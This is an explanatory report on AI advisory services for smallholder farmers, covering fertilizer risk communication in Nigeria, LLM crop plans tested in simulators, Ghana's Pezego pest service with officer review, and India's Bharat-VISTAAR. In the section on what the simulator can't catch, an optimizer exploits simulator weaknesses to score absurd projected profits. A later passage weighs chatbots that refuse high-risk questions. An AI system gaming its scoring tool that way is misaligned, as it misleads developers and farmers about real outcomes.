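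## Fertilizer spending in Nigeria when returns are uncertain

A farmer can lose money by following advice that is right on average. Fertilizer costs the same whether or not the rain comes, and a farmer who is told only the expected return can't see that the purchase loses money in some years. Researchers in northern Nigeria are testing whether farmers make better decisions when a chatbot also tells them the risk, but the trial has no results yet. Other researchers run a language model's plan through a crop simulator first, which can show that the plan gives the crop too little water but not that the farmer can't afford it.

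### A purchase that pays two years in three

Suppose the recommended amount of fertilizer for a maize plot costs 100. It produces extra maize worth 180 in a normal year and 60 in a dry one. If one year in three is dry, the extra maize is worth 140 on average, a return of 40%.

A chatbot that told the farmer to expect a 40% return would be right about the average, but in any single year she would either gain 80% or lose 40%. Over three seasons, she would have a 70% chance of at least one loss, after which she might reasonably conclude that the chatbot had been wrong.

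Whether she should buy the full amount depends on how she pays for it. The first fertilizer applied to poor soil usually raises the yield most, so suppose half the amount produces extra maize worth 95 in a normal year and 40 in a dry one.

| Average profit | Full amount | Half |
|---|---|---|
| She pays cash | 40 | 27 |
| She borrows at 20% for the season | 20 | 17 |
| She borrows and has savings of only 20 | 0 | 17 |

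In the last row, a dry year leaves the farmer 60 short of repaying her loan if she bought the full amount of fertilizer. She uses her savings of 20 and has to sell animals to raise the other 40. Her neighbours are selling theirs too, so she gets only 40% of what the animals are worth and has to sell 100 worth. She is therefore right to buy half the fertilizer, while a neighbour who can pay cash is right to buy the full amount. A chatbot that doesn't ask about debt and savings will give them both the same advice.

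The same problem affects maps of where fertilizer pays. The University of Virginia's Darden School of Business notes that the more common measure of profitability doesn't account for how often a farmer's return falls below the level she needs. IFPRI's *Profitability of climate smart soil fertility investment across sub Saharan Africa* (2022) instead counts fertilizer as profitable only if it returns at least 30% in at least 70% of years. The purchase in the example returns 40% on average but fails that test because it pays in only 67% of years. Roughly a quarter of the area in the IFPRI analysis didn't pass reliably.

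Gebrekidan, Chamberlin and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the risky returns to smallholder fertilizer investments in Africa*, found that areas where fertilizer has high expected returns often also have a substantial chance of loss. They call some of these areas "risk traps", because fertilizer raises yields there but is still too risky for a farmer who can't absorb a loss.

### When farmers heard about risk, they spent more

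Extension services in northern Nigeria recommend 120 kg of nitrogen, 60 kg of phosphate and 60 kg of potash per hectare of maize, whatever the soil. Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021), in *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, tested more specific advice with 792 households in 99 villages, which they divided at random into three groups. One group got the general recommendation. For the second, extension agents used an app called Nutrient Expert to work out a fertilizer rate for each farmer's plot and the expected return. The app contains a soil and crop model but no language model. The third group got the same advice as the second and also learned how much prices and returns vary.

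Maize yields rose by 19% and net revenue by 14% after two years, according to CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat research centre whose staff helped run the trial. Spending on fertilizer rose significantly only among farmers who had heard about the variation in returns. This is surprising, since a warning about losses might have put them off. Perhaps they already knew that prices vary and found a stated range less frightening than their own guess.

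The evidence for this effect is fairly thin. A rise that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the two groups differ. Oyinbo and colleagues also call the increases in spending and revenue small, and the extra information was about prices, not rainfall. Much of the yield gain may have come from how farmers applied the fertilizer. VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* explains that the comparison group got the general rates with no guidance on managing fertilizer, while the other two groups got guidance.

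### Four versions of one chatbot

The new trial replaces the extension agent with a chatbot. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026) registered it in June 2026 in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*. It includes 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, split into four groups of 420 households and 60 villages each. All the farmers can use the chatbot in their own language through the messaging app Telegram.

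| Group | What farmers get |
|---|---|
| Single figure | Fertilizer type, rate and timing, rainfall forecasts, and one expected return |
| Risk | The same, plus how harvests and prices vary and what that does to profit |
| Risk and video | The risk version, plus a short video on risk and how to ask the chatbot about it |
| Risk and game | The risk version, plus a game in which farmers choose how much to invest in fertilizer and see what it pays |

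Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of stating the risk. Comparing the video group with the risk group shows whether farmers need the idea explained before they can use it. The researchers gave the video and game groups roughly equal exposure to information about risk, so any difference between them should come from making choices and seeing the results rather than watching a video. The game also encourages farmers to ask the chatbot how likely a return is.

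The trial can't show whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot, because every group has it. It also can't separate the effects of rainfall risk and price risk, because farmers hear about both together.

The outcomes include fertilizer spending, trust, yield and profit, and each will be hard to interpret. Average spending could stay the same even if farmers made better decisions, because those with savings might buy more and those in debt might buy less. Profit depends on the weather, so if the rains are good, the farmers who bought the most fertilizer will probably earn the most, even if the purchase was a bad bet when they made it. Including 240 villages only partly solves this problem, because villages in the same region share much of their weather.

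The registration gives no figure for the smallest effect the trial can detect. If yields vary as much as Oyinbo and colleagues assumed when they planned the earlier trial, the new one could reliably detect a yield difference of about 18% or more between two groups. The real difference is likely to be smaller, since all four groups get fertilizer advice. Farmers' understanding of the risk, a secondary outcome, may be more informative.

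The researchers planned to introduce the chatbot, video and game in the first half of June 2026, and the trial runs until the end of 2027. The registration contains no results.

A chatbot that states a risk can also get the risk wrong. If it tells a farmer that she will lose money one year in three when the true figure is one in two, it has confidently misstated the risk. The trial's outcomes don't include whether the chatbot's probabilities match what happens.

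### Testing a season's plan before the farmer sees it

A chatbot needs some source for its numbers, and one option is a crop simulator. Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues (2026), in *Agri-SAGE*, connected a language model to APSIM, a widely used program that calculates day by day how a crop grows from the weather, the soil and what the farmer does. The system, which they published in July, works in four steps:

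1. Software searches about 1,000 research papers and official guidance from the Indian state of Karnataka for passages that fit the farm's soil, weather and crop stage.
2. The language model, a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, writes a plan for the whole season, with a sowing date and the dates and amounts of fertilizer and irrigation.
3. APSIM simulates the season under that plan.
4. The model receives the simulated yield and measures of how short the crop was of water and nitrogen, then revises the plan, up to four times.

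The researchers tested the system on maize in Mandya, Karnataka, using weather from 2015 to 2024. They compared the region's official schedule, which stays the same every year, with three ways of prompting the model. All the yields are simulated.

| Plan | Ten-year average (kg per hectare) | 2019 drought (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Official schedule | 8,110 | 7,022 |
| Model criticizes and revises its plan | 9,045 | 8,168 |
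| Model also keeps notes from earlier seasons | 9,002 | 7,988 |
| Model compares three plans before choosing | 9,262 | 8,825 |

The gains average 11% to 14%, and some came from sowing earlier in 2019, a drought year. The official schedule set sowing for mid-June, so the maize reached its most sensitive stage at the height of the drought. The model that compared three plans set it for 15 May, and the crop finished growing before the worst heat.

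A farmer in May 2019 couldn't have known to do this. Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agri-SCHOLAR*, a successor from much of the same team, that Agri-SAGE refined its plans using the whole season's actual weather. The official schedule didn't use that information, so some of the 11% to 14% comes from hindsight.

Agri-SCHOLAR removes most of the hindsight by updating its advice each week, using the weather so far, a seven-day forecast with realistic errors, and the rest of the season from a similar past year. A small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, sets sensible limits on fertilizer and water, and an ordinary optimization program tests many amounts within those limits in the crop simulator APSIM. Over 11 simulated maize seasons, yields were higher than under the official schedule by 15% at an irrigated site and 22% at a rain-fed one. Profit after a charge for environmental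 damage was 17% and 23% higher, respectively.

Agri-SCHOLAR saved water by irrigating less often. In 2023, 332 mm of rain fell at the irrigated site in the first few weeks, but the official schedule still included three irrigations by week four and six in all. Agri-SCHOLAR irrigated once, applying 63 mm during a dry spell in week six. The nitrogen figures are less clear. The paper reports that the official schedule used about 77% more nitrogen than Agri-SCHOLAR, but it also lists 150 kg per hectare for the schedule and 180 kg for Agri-SCHOLAR, and the 180 kg excludes the nitrogen in another fertilizer that Agri-SCHOLAR applied at sowing.

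### What the simulator can't catch

A simulator is good at finding plans that conflict with how crops use water and nitrogen. During the 2019 drought, the APSIM simulator showed severe water stress under one of the language model's first plans, and the model added a thick mulch to slow evaporation. A simulator can also show that heavy rain would wash away a dose of nitrogen before the crop could take it up. A language model working only from documents could easily miss both problems.

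But Agri-SAGE optimized only for yield and left out costs. One of its 2019 plans called for five tonnes of manure per hectare, which the test treated as free. The simulator also doesn't account for whether the local shop has urea or what maize will sell for, and APSIM doesn't normally simulate fall armyworm or leaf disease. A plan that does well in the simulator can therefore still lose money on the farm.

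An optimizer can also exploit a simulator's weaknesses. When Charan and colleagues removed the language model's limits, the optimizer's plan for 2019 applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare in the first week (about 13 tonnes of urea), along with about six metres of irrigation water. The projected profit was about $6,400 per hectare, but under the real weather the simulated farm lost $2,887.

Fixed upper limits based on the official schedule prevented the absurd doses but still allowed some bad ones. In one season, the optimizer applied 190 kg of nitrogen at planting, when seedlings can't use that much. In another, it recommended 2.8 kg per hectare, which is too little to spread. These plans earned 2.5% more simulated profit than those made with the language model's limits, so a developer who looked only at profit would have chosen them.

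Another problem is that APSIM both guided the plans and scored them. If it overestimates how maize responds to a late dose of nitrogen, for example, the system will learn to recommend late doses and score higher for doing so. Tests with more than one simulator suggest that this matters. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to manage crops in one simulator and tested it in another. In four of the six pairings, it did worse than the same model without that training. The cause isn't certain, because changing simulators also changed the information and units the model received. Gui and colleagues warn against using such models to schedule planting or inputs without local agronomic review and field trials.

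The same study shows how much a model's performance depends on information about the state of the field. The trained model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 on most versions of one task, where 0 means applying nothing and 1 means following a simple set of agronomic rules. When the researchers withheld the information that shows whether the crop needs water or nutrients, the score fell to 0.94. A chatbot lacks similar information when a farmer asks how much to irrigate without mentioning the soil.

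### What a wrong fertilizer rate costs

Researchers have rarely measured how much the fertilizer rates that language models recommend differ from the right ones. Durgude's comparison of four chatbots in South Asia found that some recommended too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium, but Durgude doesn't give the amounts. Research on fertilizer itself gives a better idea of what such errors cost.

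Even a model that repeated official guidance accurately could recommend far too much or too little fertilizer. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes six English wheat fields for which the national guide recommended 190 to 210 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The most profitable rates, measured afterwards, ranged from 10 to 322 kg, so the guide was at least 180 kg too high for one field and at least 112 kg too low for another.

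Too much nitrogen mostly wastes money and pollutes water. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, a company's usual programme applied 123 kg more nitrogen per hectare than the researchers recommended, equivalent to more than five 50 kg bags of urea. The yield was not significantly higher.

Applying too little fertilizer can lose far more grain. In a later trial on the same farm, wheat with no nitrogen yielded 4.0 tonnes per hectare, and the first 50 kg added 2.3 tonnes. Higher rates made no clear further difference. An error of 50 kg therefore does much more harm to a farmer who applies almost none than to one who already applies plenty. Fertilizer use is low in northern Nigeria, so advice that leads a farmer there to buy none could lose him a large part of a normal year's harvest.

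Nitrogen advice can affect grain protein as well as yield. When the researchers' statistical model recommended less nitrogen than usual, grain protein was lower at all five sites, and significantly lower at four. Wheat for bread flour typically needs 13% protein, and farmers get a lower price for wheat that falls short.

The language model in this study, Gemini 3 Pro, only rearranged nitrogen doses when a grower reported a problem such as waterlogged soil or a smaller budget. The statistical model set the season's total. An agronomist reviewed all 18 proposals. One was wrong because Gemini had treated wheat for flour as wheat for animal feed, which doesn't need the extra protein. The agronomist caught the error and reversed it the same day.

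With only 18 proposals, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%. The software also let Gemini lower the season's total but never raise it. That limit protects against waste and pollution but not against applying too little fertilizer, which treating bread wheat as feed wheat would tend to cause.

### Watering too much or too little

Irrigation errors are better documented, though mostly in simulations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model use past weather and soil records to propose irrigation for potatoes and maize in Michigan, Texas and Colorado. Software simulated the effects of each proposal, and the model could revise it before the software made the final choice. The researchers gave each version a combined score for water use, crop stress, runoff and drainage, where lower was better.

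| Part removed | Irrigation with and without it | Score with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of what happens next | 3.29 mm, then 0.45 mm | 149.5, then 730.5 |
| Checking and revising the proposal | 2.47 mm, then 3.19 mm | 109.1, then 180.5 |

When the simulation was removed, the system saved water by underwatering the crop. It used more water than necessary without the revision step. A developer who measured only water use would have thought that removing the simulation was an improvement.

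GPT-4o used water inefficiently on its contest plot in Nebraska and wasn't among the best for profit either. Walters attributes the profit ranking partly to simple decisions about selling the grain, which the model didn't make.

Some models make irrigation errors even when nothing is uncertain. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes a drone experiment in which language models collected soil readings and applied a fixed rule to decide whether to irrigate. Irrigating was the right decision about half the time. A GPT model and a DeepSeek model each decided correctly in only 40% of runs, no better than tossing a coin. GPT tended to irrigate when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have. Another model, GLM, completed the whole task correctly in 90% of runs.

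A few lines of ordinary code could have applied that rule without error, so a developer has little reason to leave the decision to a language model. But code that outputs a single number still has the same weakness as the 40% return. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026) points out that the most accurate irrigation forecasting models give one figure without showing when it might be wrong. If a model gave a range for soil moisture, a farmer could irrigate when the whole range was too dry, wait when none of it was, and check the soil by hand when only part of it was.

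## Checking advice against rules and experts in Ghana

A crop simulator can identify a plan that leaves maize short of water, but it doesn't cover which pesticides a country has approved or what the local shop sells. A database can list the approved pesticides, and an extension officer usually knows what the shop sells. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pest advice service for Ghana that uses both a database and extension officers. HITL stands for "human in the loop", meaning a person reviews the software's advice. In tests published in July 2026, 94% of the service's answers to simulated questions complied with every rule, compared with 62% for the same language model on its own. When officers reviewed 135 of the service's answers, they made substantive changes to 19.

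### One armyworm report from start to finish

One of the paper's examples is a report of fall armyworm on maize at Ejura, in Ghana's Ashanti Region. There are three caterpillars per plant, the maize is in its late vegetative stage, and the forecast is for rain within 24 hours. The farmer photographs the pest and the app suggests its name, according to Mutus Tech's *AI pest detection as an optional crop-health signal*, a page from the British company that helped develop Pezego. He confirms the crop and growth stage, and the app adds the local weather. The report then goes through up to six steps:

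1. **Match.** Software looks for a similar case that an officer has already approved. If it finds one, it sends the stored answer and skips the next three steps.
2. **Lookup.** Otherwise, a language model turns the report into a database query for registered pesticides.
3. **Draft.** The model writes advice from the results. Its instructions forbid any chemical that the results don't list.
4. **Check.** The same model, with different instructions, checks that each chemical is on Ghana's register, that the dose suits the growth stage and that no local ban applies. It sends a faulty draft back for rewriting.
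5. **Review.** An extension officer for the farmer's area approves or edits the draft.
6. **Delivery.** The farmer gets the advice and a button for calling the officer. The approved answer joins the store.

Steps 2 to 4 use GPT-5.4-nano, a small model much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. The same model writes and checks, so it may repeat its own mistake. Ordinary code could compare a chemical's name with the register more reliably.

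The paper is inconsistent about whether an officer sees a stored answer again before it goes out. It describes officers verifying advice before it reaches the farmer, but also stored answers going out in under a second, which leaves no time for anyone to read them.

### When an old answer fits a new question

To decide whether a stored answer is close enough, the software calculates

s = 0.6 × location + 0.4 × description

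Location measures how well the two places match, and description measures how similar the two accounts of the damage are in meaning. The software reuses the answer if s is at least 0.83. If the crop, pest or growth stage differs, s is zero. A rule like this would have stopped a stored soybean plan from reaching Mr Wu's sesame field.

The threshold is less strict than it looks for farms close together. With a location score of 1, the description needs to score only 0.575. With a location score of 0.8, it needs 0.875, and if the location score is below about 0.72, even an identical description isn't enough.

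A loose match on the description could matter because software that compares text by meaning often handles numbers badly. It might treat "three larvae per plant" and "one larva on every tenth plant" as nearly the same, though only the first may justify spraying.

The formula also leaves out the weather and the date. An officer might have approved the stored answer in a dry week, when spraying right away was good advice, but at Ejura the rain could wash the spray off. The authorities may also have withdrawn the product since the officer approved the answer. The service could catch a withdrawal by repeating the registration check whenever it reuses an answer, which would take a fraction of a second.

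Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95. Lower thresholds let the service reuse more answers, but more of its answers then broke a rule.

### Passing every rule at once

The main score is the policy alignment rate, the share of answers that pass every rule. For N answers and M rules, it is

alignment = (1/N) Σ (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_M)

Each c is 1 if the answer passes that rule and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the product zero. This suits pesticides, because advice to use a registered one at a legal dose is still bad if the farmer has to harvest before it is safe to do so.

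The score falls quickly as the rules add up. If failures are independent, these are the shares of answers that pass everything:

| Number of rules | Each passed 99% of the time | Each passed 98% of the time | Each passed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |

The second score, usefulness, is less strict. It averages the share of requirements that each answer meets, such as stating the dose, the dilution and the safety precautions. If those three were the only requirements, a score of 0.95 could mean that 15% of answers left out the dose.

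### What each check added

The researchers ran 1,240 simulated pest reports through Pezego and four simpler systems, using GPT-5.4-nano and then a small open-weight model based on Qwen3.5. Ninety-five percent of responses arrived within the times given.

| System | Alignment, GPT | Usefulness, GPT | Time, GPT | Alignment, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.78 | 8.4 s | 0.44 |
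| With document search | 0.71 | 0.84 | 12.1 s | 0.53 |
| With database lookup | 0.83 | 0.88 | 14.8 s | 0.68 |
| With lookup, checking and rewriting | 0.89 | 0.90 | 28.6 s | 0.79 |
| Pezego, which also reuses answers | 0.94 | 0.95 | 12.9 s | 0.86 |

Replacing document search with a database lookup produced the largest gain for both models. A passage about armyworm may mention a chemical without making clear whether farmers can use it on maize at a given stage, while a database can have a separate entry for each combination of chemical, crop and stage. The Qwen model with all the checks scored higher than GPT with the lookup alone, so a developer may gain more from adding checks than from paying for a better model.

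Checking and rewriting nearly doubled the waiting time, but reusing stored answers saved more time than those steps added. Pezego answered 739 of the 1,240 reports (59.6%) from its store. But a farmer with an unusual problem still has to wait for the full process. These times exclude an officer's review, which could take far longer than the software.

Some stored answers apparently contained errors too. If Pezego's newly written answers scored the same as those from the system without a store (0.89), its reused answers must have scored about 0.97 to bring the average up to 0.94. About 20 reused answers would then have broken a rule.

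The reuse rate could be lower in practice because simulated reports tend to repeat the situations their designers thought of. Real farmers leave out the growth stage or describe the damage in words that match nothing in the store.

A stronger model, GPT-5.5-pro, graded the answers. Li and colleagues validated it by comparing its verdicts with officers' decisions on the 135 reviewed reports. It flagged 16 of the 19 reports that officers had changed substantively, and two that they had accepted. Li and colleagues give its accuracy as 91.9%, but these counts work out to 96.3%. The comparison is also somewhat imprecise, because officers often changed an answer for reasons other than a broken rule.

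### What the officers changed

The 135 reports came from training sessions for officers. The officers approved 102 drafts as written, made minor edits to 14 and made substantive edits to 19 (14%). With a sample this size, the true rate of substantive edits could be from about 9% to 21%.

Sixteen of the 19 involved the choice of pesticide or its dose. Officers added the names of brands that local shops sell, or a dilution such as 30–40 ml per knapsack sprayer. Nine included changes to safety precautions, and nine included changes to advice on inspecting the field or controlling weeds without chemicals.

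Many of these edits added missing information instead of correcting errors, but those additions can still be important. An officer who adds "30–40 ml per knapsack" spares the farmer from converting grams of active ingredient per hectare, which prevents a likely misreading. However, the categories don't separate missing brand names from doses that would have killed a crop, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how often the advice was dangerous.

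Li and colleagues also surveyed 30 officers, almost all of those in the pilot districts. Fourteen (47%) agreed that they had noticed the AI making mistakes. The paper describes this as mistakes in nearly half of cases, which would be a different and much worse finding.

The evidence that Pezego saved crops is weak. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed believed it had saved most of their crop, but the researchers had no comparison group, and farmers can't easily tell what would have happened without the advice. Officers disagreed widely about the benefit, with four thinking farmers could avoid less than 5% of yield loss and five thinking more than 50%.

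Three of the paper's eight authors work for Mutus Tech, though the paper declares no competing interests. Mutus Tech's *Pezego launches AI powered pest identification and climate smart management tool* identifies one of them, Qing Xue, as the company's director of product management. Innovate UK Business Connect's *SmartPest-Ghana* lists Mutus Tech, the University of Ghana and the University of Sheffield as partners in the project to adapt the app for Ghana. The other five authors work at the two universities. A test by someone else would be more convincing, although developers often test their own systems.

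### Too many farmers for one officer

The officers in the survey supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, though a few very large figures probably raise the average. According to MyJoyOnline's *Generating insights for crop pest and disease surveillance from affected farmers*, Ghana's agriculture ministry reported one officer for every 1,850 farmers in 2018.

Suppose each of the 1,481 farmers sends one report a month and the officer takes five minutes to review each answer. That comes to 123 hours a month, about three-quarters of a full-time job. If the officer doesn't review stored answers, the total falls to 50 hours. But armyworms arrive in outbreaks, and if all the farmers reported them in the same week, the officer would need those 50 hours in that week.

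An officer with that many drafts to review may start approving them without reading them properly, especially if he rarely finds anything wrong. Suppose that 14% of drafts need a change and he catches 90% of those. Faulty advice then reaches 1.4% of farmers. If a better model cuts the share of faulty drafts to 3%, but the officer gets used to good drafts and catches only half of the faulty ones, faulty advice reaches 1.5% of farmers, slightly more than before.

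Careless approval would also be hard to notice in the statistics, because Li and colleagues count a draft as correct if the officer accepts it. An officer who approved everything would give the software a perfect score. Careless approval would mislead farmers too, since 34 of the 36 surveyed trusted advice more when they knew an officer had checked it.

A service can measure this problem by occasionally giving officers drafts that contain a known mistake and recording how many they catch. If an officer approves one of these drafts, the service has to withdraw it before it reaches a farmer. The service could also hide the dose at first and have the officer enter it from the label, so that he can't just agree with the number on the screen.

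### One mistake on fifty farms

Reusing answers saves officers' time but changes how errors spread. Suppose officers have approved 100 stored answers, one of them wrong, and the service sends each one to 50 farmers. The error rate is 1%, the same as if the service wrote every answer from scratch and got one in 100 wrong. But the same wrong answer goes to 50 farmers with the same crop and pest, mostly in the same area and perhaps in the same month. Villagers can usually help one family whose farm fails, but they may not be able to help 50.

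Even correct advice can cause trouble if every farm in a district follows it. Armyworms that survive an insecticide go on to breed, so resistance spreads faster if all the neighbours spray the same product.

But repeated mistakes are easier to find. O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* reported in 2024 that Digital Green manually reviewed 15% of its usage logs. If reviewers choose answers at random, they have a 15% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once and an 80% chance of seeing one that occurs ten times. They are almost certain to see one that occurs 50 times.

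A repeated mistake is also easier to fix, because one correction protects everyone who asks later. In Pezego, officers' edits feed back into the stored answers. A service would still need a list of the farmers who already received the old answer, so it could tell them not to spray.

### Sorting questions by risk

Officers would have more time for each draft if they saw only the dangerous ones. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, a June 2026 proposal built around the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, describes a way to select them. Software first detects whether a question is high-risk. If so, it retrieves evidence and checks whether there is enough to support an answer. If there isn't, it refuses to answer or passes the question to a person. It also logs high-risk questions, refusals and the results of human reviews.

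The proposal also includes rules for each kind of risk:

| Topic | The model should | The model should not |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Cite the label or official guidance | Recommend off-label doses or unclear mixtures |
| Disease | List possible causes and how to check them | Give a definite diagnosis from text alone |
| Fertilizer and investment | Mention soil tests, crop stage and local conditions | Promise a fixed yield or profit |

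Wu's plan would probably have failed the pesticide rule, because it mixed four products and one of them had no approval for sesame.

This workflow takes less of officers' time than Pezego, where they review every newly written draft, but a high-risk question that the software misjudges may never reach an officer. If a farmer asks why his leaves are turning yellow, the question may look harmless because it doesn't mention a chemical, but the answer may recommend one. Developers could reduce this problem by also sorting the answers and sending any that name a pesticide or a dose for review.

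Judging whether there is enough evidence is harder. A model might retrieve several accurate pages about fomesafen in soybean and treat them as good evidence for sesame. In the Bengali tests, models gave unsupported chemical advice even when they had the right passage. The proposal involved no model training or testing, so nobody knows how often this workflow would stop a bad answer or refuse a good one.

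Refusing to answer also has a downside. Two-thirds of the farmers surveyed in Ghana said that before Pezego, they had dealt with pests by buying sprays from a local shop without advice. If a chatbot refuses to answer and no officer replies within a day or so, many would probably go back to doing that. A service that refuses high-risk questions therefore needs people ready to answer them.

### What India publishes about Bharat-VISTAAR

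India's government runs a far larger service, Bharat-VISTAAR, which gives farmers advice on crops, pests, weather, prices and government schemes. Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* reports that the service launched on 17 February 2026 with a budget of 1.5 billion rupees. Farmers can use an app or website, or phone a voice assistant if they have no smartphone. Its crop advice draws on data from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, the national research body.

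The junior agriculture minister told parliament that the service complies with India's data protection law, follows official cybersecurity guidelines and undergoes periodic security audits. A security audit can test whether someone could steal farmers' records, so it doesn't show whether the service recommends the right dose.

*How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, describes the data sources in more detail but gives no accuracy test or error rate. Its claim of more than 140 million connected farmers looks like a target, since the same page estimates that India has 110 million land-owning farmers. The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* describes connecting 145 million farmers as the platform's aim.

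The most specific account of checks is in a 2026 government casebook from the IndiaAI Mission, which describes MahaVISTAAR, the version for the state of Maharashtra. According to the casebook, the service draws its answers from verified sources, uses confidence thresholds, cites its sources clearly and lets users give feedback. The casebook doesn't state the thresholds, what happens to answers that fall below them or how often answers are wrong. Models' confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy, so a threshold needs testing before anyone relies on it. The service had answered more than 1.5 million questions, so a 1% error rate would mean more than 15,000 wrong answers.

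The system's planners had intended to measure its quality. In a 2024 presentation on the VISTAAR network, Namita Singh listed the goal of establishing a benchmark and scoring above 90% on it. She also reported that ranking search results with GPT-4 Turbo had cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 23% to zero in recent tests, at six times the cost. The result is encouraging, but a small test can easily miss rare errors. None of the 2026 accounts includes a score on the planned benchmark.

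Publishing such scores matters more as the service grows. In November 2026, the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy reported that the state of Telangana was introducing the service in Telugu. Each new language needs its own test, because a model that gives the right dose in Hindi may get a product's name or a local unit of land wrong in Telugu.

A national service can also do harm by giving many farmers advice that would be right for any one of them. The Secretariat reports that experts worry that if AI recommends the same crop to too many people, they could produce a glut and crash the price. Checking individual answers would not catch this, so the government would have to monitor how many farmers get each recommendation.

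### An assurance case for a farm adviser

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of a service like Pezego would write one before launch, and an independent reviewer would look for flaws in it.

The assurance case would start with the **permitted uses**, which should go no further than the evidence. Mutus Tech lists ten crops in Pezego's Ghana coverage, including cassava, cocoa and plantain. But the farmers surveyed were maize growers in one region, and Li and colleagues say future pilots should test those three crops. The first permitted use might therefore be insect pests of maize in the two pilot regions, with an officer reviewing every answer that names a pesticide. Mutus Tech already says the app is not "a standalone IPM prescription system" (IPM is integrated pest management), and an assurance case would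 require the software to enforce that limit.

Next comes **evidence for each risk**. An overall accuracy score isn't enough, because it can hide a rare but serious failure.

| Risk | Evidence needed | Evidence for Pezego so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered product or wrong dose | Real questions, with answers checked by people | 0.94 alignment on simulated questions, graded by a model |
| Wrong pest | Field photographs with confirmed identifications | 25 of 30 officers agreed that the AI identifies pests well |
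| Officer misses a mistake | Drafts with planted mistakes | None |
| Stored answer is out of date | Old answers rechecked against the current register | None reported separately |
| Farmer misreads the dose | Farmers measure out the product while someone watches | None |

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the whole service's answers are dangerous, a developer needs about 3,000 test answers, none of them dangerous. Testing the software and the officers separately takes far fewer. About 150 drafts without a dangerous error would show that the software makes one less than 2% of the time. Officers catching all of 60 planted errors would show that they miss fewer than 5%. Multiplying these two limits gives 0.1%, or one in 1,000, from 210 tests, though with somewhat less confidence.

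That shortcut works only if officers catch the software's real errors as reliably as they catch the planted ones. If the planted errors are absurd doses and the real ones are plausible products for the wrong crop, the result will be far too optimistic. The planted errors should therefore be copies of mistakes the model has made.

Monitoring continues after launch because the model, the pesticide register and the pests all change. The developer would repeat the tests after every model update, have agronomists review a random sample of answers and keep testing officers with planted errors. It would also phone some farmers a few weeks after they received pesticide advice, since many whose crops suffer won't report the damage.

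For **incident reporting**, the service needs to record the question, the answer, the model version, the documents retrieved and the officer who approved the answer. Outsiders investigating Wu's loss had little of this information. The developer should also publish serious incidents so that other services can check whether their own models make the same mistake.

Finally, the developer needs a rule for stopping, written before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running. One confirmed crop death should be enough to withdraw the stored answer that caused it. The threshold for pausing all pesticide advice can be calculated from the expected number of harmful answers. If the assurance case allows one harmful answer in 1,000 and the service gives 2,000 pesticide answers a week, the developer should expect two harmful answers a week. At that rate, six or more in a week would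 happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so six might seem a sensible threshold.

But if only one harmed farmer in ten reports the loss, the developer should expect one report every five weeks. Two reports in a week would be as unlikely as six harmful answers, so the service should pause at two. A developer who doesn't know how many losses go unreported can't set this threshold properly, which is another reason to phone farmers.

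During a pause, farmers will still have armyworms in their maize. The service would need to tell farmers plainly that the automatic advice is off and keep sending urgent reports to officers, who could advise by phone using the product label.

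## Who pays when the advice is wrong

If a crop dies because every check failed, the farmer usually bears the loss. He may recover some of it from a careless human adviser, but a claim against a chatbot's provider is harder to win. Tzachor complained in *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024) that liability for such advice remained "largely unexamined". Since then, a Chinese court has ruled on a chatbot's mistake, and the European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, but those rules don't cover the loss of most commercial crops.

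### What a licensed adviser has to do

The California Legislature's *Division 6. Pest Control Operations* requires a state licence for anyone who recommends a particular pesticide application on a particular property. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Chapter 3. Pest Control Operations* sets a pass mark of 70% for the licence exams and requires 40 hours of further training in each two-year licence period. A language model could probably pass the exams, since GPT-4 scored at least 79% on quizzes for crop advisers in 2023. But the licence also brings duties that a chatbot's provider doesn't normally take on.

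California's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12003* requires an adviser to give the farmer a signed and dated recommendation before anyone sprays. The recommendation must name the pesticide, dose, pest, crop and field, and warn of any damage the adviser should have known was possible. The adviser must keep a copy for a year. If a Californian adviser had written Mr Wu's spray plan, he would have had to sign a recommendation to use fomesafen on sesame, and he would have broken the law by leaving out a warning about possible damage.

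The state can revoke a licence if an adviser doesn't put advice in writing, makes false statements in it, or repeatedly recommends clearly excessive or ineffective treatments. An adviser probably wouldn't lose his licence over one honest mistake, but the farmer could still sue. California's *Food and Agricultural Code section 12001* exempts government and University of California staff from licensing, but only if they put advice about a specific field in writing.

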